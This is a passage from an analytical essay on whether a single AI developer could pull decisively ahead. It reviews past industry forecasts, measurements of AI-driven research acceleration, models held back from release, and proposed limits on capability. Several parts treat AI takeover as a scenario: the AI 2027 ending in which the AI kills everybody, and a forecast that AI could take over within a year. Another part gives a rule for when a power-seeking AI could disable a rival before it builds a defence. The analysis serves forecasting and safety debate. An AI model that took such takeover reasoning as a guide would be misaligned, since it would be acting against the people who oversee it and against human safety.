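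Google would probably still have faced serious competitors by 2026, but they would have started later, and Google might have led alone for several years first. Internal plans for very large language models at Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, written before GPT-3, would be good evidence that competitors would have emerged anyway.

### What insiders got wrong

Musk made his best-known forecast in an email on 26 December 2018, which sdan (2024) reproduces. He put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. He added that he really hoped he was wrong.

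People often quote the number without the condition. OpenAI did change. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that summer, so strictly speaking the forecast did not fail. But Musk was clearly wrong about how much money OpenAI needed to become relevant. GPT-3 came out 17 months after his email, and Cottier estimates that all the computing behind it, including experiments, cost about $49 million. OpenAI needed billions a year only later, to stay in front.

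Altman also underrated his own company. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes a message from October 2020 in which he wrote that OpenAI couldn't match DeepMind without many billions of dollars. By then GPT-3 had been out for four months, and DeepMind had released nothing like it.

Anthropic made a more sweeping prediction to investors in 2023. TechCrunch reported that April that the company expected those who trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations. The forecast is about models that come after 2026, so it can't be proved wrong yet. Because it referred to companies in the plural, it would also be right if a small group led and nobody else could join them. That version has held up reasonably well, since no company started after the pitch has joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the front. But there is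 little sign so far of any company getting too far ahead to catch, because the leaders still usually match one another within about two months.

A month after the report on Anthropic's pitch, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer who predicted nearly the opposite. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, because volunteers were improving small open models very quickly. He wrote that they were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million. He also thought people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

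He was right that open models would stay close behind, but wrong about how that would affect the leaders' business. Open-weight models have trailed by months in most estimates, and many customers find that lead worth paying for. The closest open models are also no longer small or cheap to make. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, whereas the models praised in the memo had 13 billion.

Each of these forecasts closely followed a striking event. Musk despaired of OpenAI in January 2018 within an hour of seeing a chart of Google's papers. The report on Anthropic's pitch came weeks after GPT-4, which had opened the longest lead of the period, and the Google engineer wrote after Meta's first Llama model had leaked. This timing is good evidence for the fourth explanation. But the forecasters also had something to gain. Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, Anthropic was raising money, and the engineer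 wanted Google to change its strategy. A prediction that the leaders will soon be impossible to catch gives investors a strong reason to invest now, and several companies can make the same argument to different investors. If enough investors are persuaded, they fund several competing companies, and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

### What those who expected many developers had in common

Hanson, Drexler, Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about much, but they all expected AI to be useful, and mostly for sale, long before it outdid people at everything. Hanson imagined firms trading tools and parts, Drexler a range of services, and Kokotajlo chatbots that the public would use. Christiano expected investors to pay for each weaker version on the way. They could predict competition without knowing which companies would exist, because if imperfect AI is worth buying, more than one company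 will want to sell it.

Their more specific reasons have a mixed record:

- Christiano came closest, with his forecast of enormous spending.
- Hanson was right that ideas would spread between developers, but wrong about Cyc.
- Drexler expected many providers because he thought advanced AI would consist of many specialised systems. There are many providers, but the leading ones sell general models that do thousands of different jobs.
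- Kokotajlo correctly thought that high costs would keep the number of developers down, but he left out Anthropic, which now shares the lead.

People who predicted many competing developers were right for roughly the right general reason, but often wrong about the details. Their success is also weaker evidence of insight than it looks, because competition is normal in most industries and somebody who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast.

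### Ranking the explanations

The third explanation, that people did not expect profitable products so early, seems the most important. It accounts for the errors of people who understood scaling well, such as Karpathy and Musk. The Google engineer made a related mistake in the other direction by underestimating what customers would pay for the best models. The explanation also fits the people who were right, since early products were the one thing they all expected.

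The second most important cause was the belief that advanced AI would depend on a few insights. This belief explains why Yudkowsky, the most influential writer to expect one project to get far ahead, thought a small team could do it. It ranks below the first cause because OpenAI's founders gave it up and still expected a single winner, although a different one.

The fear of a single winner ranks third among the explanations, but its rank is the least certain. It explains why OpenAI exists, and indirectly why Anthropic does, but fear alone would not have kept either company going. OpenAI's donors gave it about half of what DeepMind spent in 2016, and it survived because investors and then customers paid far more. If it turned out that no other company had planned to challenge Google before GPT-3, this explanation would deserve first place.

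The fourth-ranked explanation is that people assumed the current field of developers would stay much the same. This accounts well for insiders' mistakes between 2018 and 2023, but not for texts written before DeepMind existed. The fifth is that a single developer is convenient to write about, which explains many stories but few sincere forecasts. The comparison with nuclear weapons ranks last. People used it often, but the second country to build a bomb did so about four years after the first, so anyone who took that history seriously would have expected a rival to catch up.

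## Could one developer still pull away?

One developer could still pull away, even though the leading American companies have usually matched one another within about two months. The case for a single winner depends on what happens once AI does most AI research, which it probably did not yet do by December 2026. As in Bostrom's example, several developers can stay close together until AI does most of the research, and one can still win afterward.

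### A decisive lead without a sudden leap

Bostrom's argument applies most easily to a takeoff of days or weeks. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a gradual takeoff could have the same result. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

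Kokotajlo began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years is equivalent to those 30 years. He considered a one-year lead normal for technology projects.

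A project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project uses its own secret discoveries plus everything that others publish, so the project with the most secrets can use the most discoveries. He expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people would still do the leaking. His example was the Soviet atomic bomb, which came four years after the American one despite Soviet spying.

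Readers raised several objections:

- **Money.** A company that refuses to sell its technology earns less than its competitors. In a very fast-growing economy, the investors who could support it one year would be too poor to do so the next. Another reader suggested a way round this, which is to sell the use of an AI and keep its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. The leading developers of 2026 do exactly that.
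- **Size.** A project that spent $1 billion a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy, some 17 doublings short of the whole. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had an even smaller share of the region's income when he landed in Mexico, which he ruled three years later. Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year is six doublings up from $1 billion.
- **Politics.** American forces in Afghanistan had something close to a 30-year lead in weapons, and the invasion still ended in political defeat.

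Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has ten secret ideas and its rivals find 60 a year, the rivals need two months to catch up. If the rivals' research becomes ten times as fast, the same ten ideas keep the leader ahead for only six days.

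If two projects share nothing, the time gap between them stays constant, as with Bostrom's cyclists. But Kokotajlo compared public discoveries to a strong wind behind two accelerating cars. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but his correction leaves Bostrom's argument largely intact. A general speed-up shortens a lead only until the crossover, the point after which most of the leader's progress no longer comes from outside. Kokotajlo still thought that one company could probably get a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

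### The lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) centres on a leading company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to beat both its American competitors and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. Its new data centres can train a model with a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. Each model helps to build the next, and OpenBrain's American rivals trail it by three to nine months.

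Eventually a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and politicians has to decide whether to slow down. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* describes the two endings. In one, the government continues in order to protect its lead, and the AI kills everybody. In the other, the government slows research to work on safety, and a superintelligent AI ends up advising the president.

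In November 2026 the same team brought its forecasts forward. It now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A company with AI at this level would rather have only its AI researchers than only a team of the best human ones. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given this milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029.

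Their main evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, and that this happened five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

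If they are right, developers have little time left to widen their leads before the last stage begins, so the gaps of late 2026 matter more than they would if that stage were a decade away. The team also thinks China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A theft could wipe out most of a seven-month lead. Chinese developers would still have fewer chips than American ones to run the stolen model on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

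### How close is the crossover?

If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, AI contributes 0.7 of every 1.7 units of progress, or about 41%. At twice the speed, AI would contribute half, which is roughly Bostrom's crossover, and by this crude measure Anthropic is already close to that point.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at almost the same point. The company will meet it when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress over the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has.

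This is still some way from AI that designs its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls that recursive self-improvement and in June described it as "not there yet". The measurements are also rough, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative.

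### Which leads would be long enough?

A developer can win alone only if its lead is longer than the last stage, which runs from the crossover to superintelligence. The table applies this rule to three assumed leads and three assumed lengths for that stage. The leads roughly match the typical gap between the top American developers, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the gap for open-weight models, and its long-run average gap for Chinese models, but nobody knows what the gaps will be at the crossover.

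| Assumed lead | Last stage takes 1 month | Last stage takes 3 months | Last stage takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Single winner, with 1 month to spare | No single winner, 1 month short | No single winner, 10 months short |
| 4 months | Single winner, with 3 months to spare | Single winner, with 1 month to spare | No single winner, 8 months short |
| 7 months | Single winner, with 6 months to spare | Single winner, with 4 months to spare | No single winner, 5 months short |

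Five of the nine cells give a single winner, but the first row matters most because a company has to beat its closest rival. If the last stage took three months, the American leaders would all pass the crossover in time, but a Chinese developer seven months behind would not. The result would be a small group of American winners, which falls between a single winner and an open field.

Estimates of how long the last stage would take are only rough guesses. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of the recent speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues cite a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that also gives about a year, if AI can keep improving through better software alone. If the crossover is happening about now, both estimates point to the right-hand column, where none of the leads is long enough. Christiano now expects much faster progress than he once did; *Quickly,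 There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his view that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A new method that needs little compute, of the kind Byrnes expects, could make the last stage even shorter.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, use a different rule, which makes a single winner more likely. They ask whether the first power-seeking AI could disable the second before the second had prepared a defence. It succeeds if

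attack time < lag + defence time

The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the outcome, because both systems have to go through it. Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind and needs 90 days to prepare its defence, for a total of 150 days. An attack that takes 100 days succeeds, even if the takeoff lasted for years, but one that takes 180 days comes too late.

By this rule, a two-month lead could be decisive in every column of the table. But the model assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, that an attack always works against an undefended rival, and that the two never make a deal. A company whose AI still obeyed it might not want to attack anyone. The rule therefore applies more to a race between AI systems out of human control than to one between companies.

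### Models that only their makers can use

Public lags compare release dates, but a company can use a model for research long before it sells it. The correction is simple:

true lead = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If both companies wait two months before releasing a model, the public lag matches the leader's true lead. But if the leader waits four months and the follower releases at once, a public lag of two months means a true lead of six. In the table, a six-month lead is enough to produce a single winner when the last stage takes three months.

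Anthropic's internal models have been about two months ahead of its public ones. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), used a chart from METR's study to compare them day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models scored about 5 points higher on average on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that scores on that index have recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from 15 before October 2025. Gaining 5 points takes about two months at the new rate, compared with four at the old one.

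The wait can be much longer, as it was with Claude Mythos Preview. Most Anthropic employees could use an early version in late February. Selected organisations got access in April, but Anthropic didn't offer a model of the same class for general use until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5. For more than three months, Anthropic's staff had a model that ordinary customers and most competitors could not use.

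OpenAI has had the same advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who runs the company's coding agent. He said that GPT-6 Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it let his team bring some plans forward by six months.

These delays may grow. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' best internal models are safe to release, according to Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates there, which Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*. If both companies kept these models internal, outsiders would lose track of the race. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, even in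 released models.

### Are the leaders moving apart?

A company that automates research first could improve its AI faster, which would let it automate still more. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, compared with just over $600 in mid-August.

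The two companies' percentages don't show which is ahead, because leading a quarter of all research work could be harder or easier than finishing half of a set of short tasks. But both companies are automating quickly, so it is less likely that either will get far ahead through automation alone.

Public test scores support that. If two companies had been level in October 2025 and only one had then sped up to 1.9 times the old pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic's scores, the other would have been nearly six months behind after a year. OpenAI has not fallen nearly that far behind Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in early November, and OpenAI was level with it by 26 November, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026).

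Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up, because it was behind OpenAI and Google in late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR said the difference could also be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more to benchmarks.

### Chips and secrets

A company with much better AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

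rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Squaring this gives four to nine times as much research labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

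In this model, if a company's AI gave it twice as much research labour as a competitor with the same chips, the company would improve its algorithms only about 40% faster. A developer with equal labour but a tenth of the chips would improve its algorithms at about a third of the speed. Scarce computing power therefore helps keep the American leaders close to one another, while making it harder for Chinese developers to keep up.

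Limits on computing power may not slow the leaders for long. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The model also sets no upper limit on research labour, so a company that got a hundred times as much as its competitor could move ten times as fast.

Leaks could close the gap again. Anthropic told METR it had removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things that its competitors don't know and could quickly use. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume Chinese spies have probably already got in. Automated research might eventually reduce the number of people who know a company's methods, but for now people supervise the work, and they can change jobs.

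### An agreement to stay close

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

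Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it as a measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text.

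The proposal makes sense only if several developers are close together. A company two years ahead would have no equals to bargain with, whereas one two months ahead has good reason to ask its rivals to stop at the same point. An agreement could also keep them close. If the leader waited three months at a limit, a follower two months behind would reach that limit before the leader moved on.

*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel 2026) describes a different way to slow development, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, and perhaps much longer later, before using a new model to help build a better one. If the last stage took five generations of models, 90-day waits would add about 15 months to it, more than any lead in the table. Patel would also require companies to release each model to the public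 during the wait, which would prevent them from building long leads with models they keep private.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a pause could entrench the leading developers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested bombs. That objection applies best to a complete halt, since a limit on how capable AI systems can be would still let developers further back catch up to that limit.

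### What to watch for

| What to observe | Favours one developer pulling away | Favours several staying close |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a competitor matches a new record | Over six months, on many different tests | About two months, as in 2026 |
| Gap between internal and public models | Growing at one company only | Similar at all the leaders |
| Research speed at OpenAI and Google, measured as METR did at Anthropic | Much slower than at Anthropic, or much faster | About the same |
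| Pace of progress when computing power barely grows | Doubles again within a few months | Levels off |
| Use of chips | One company turns customers away to do more research | The leaders keep selling access |

Public records would probably be too slow to give warning. If the last stage took one month, the winner would have finished long before anyone noticed that its record had stood for six months. Studies inside the companies could show a change sooner, especially if METR repeated its work at OpenAI and Google. But the companies would have to let METR publish the results, and a developer that was pulling away would have the most reason to refuse.
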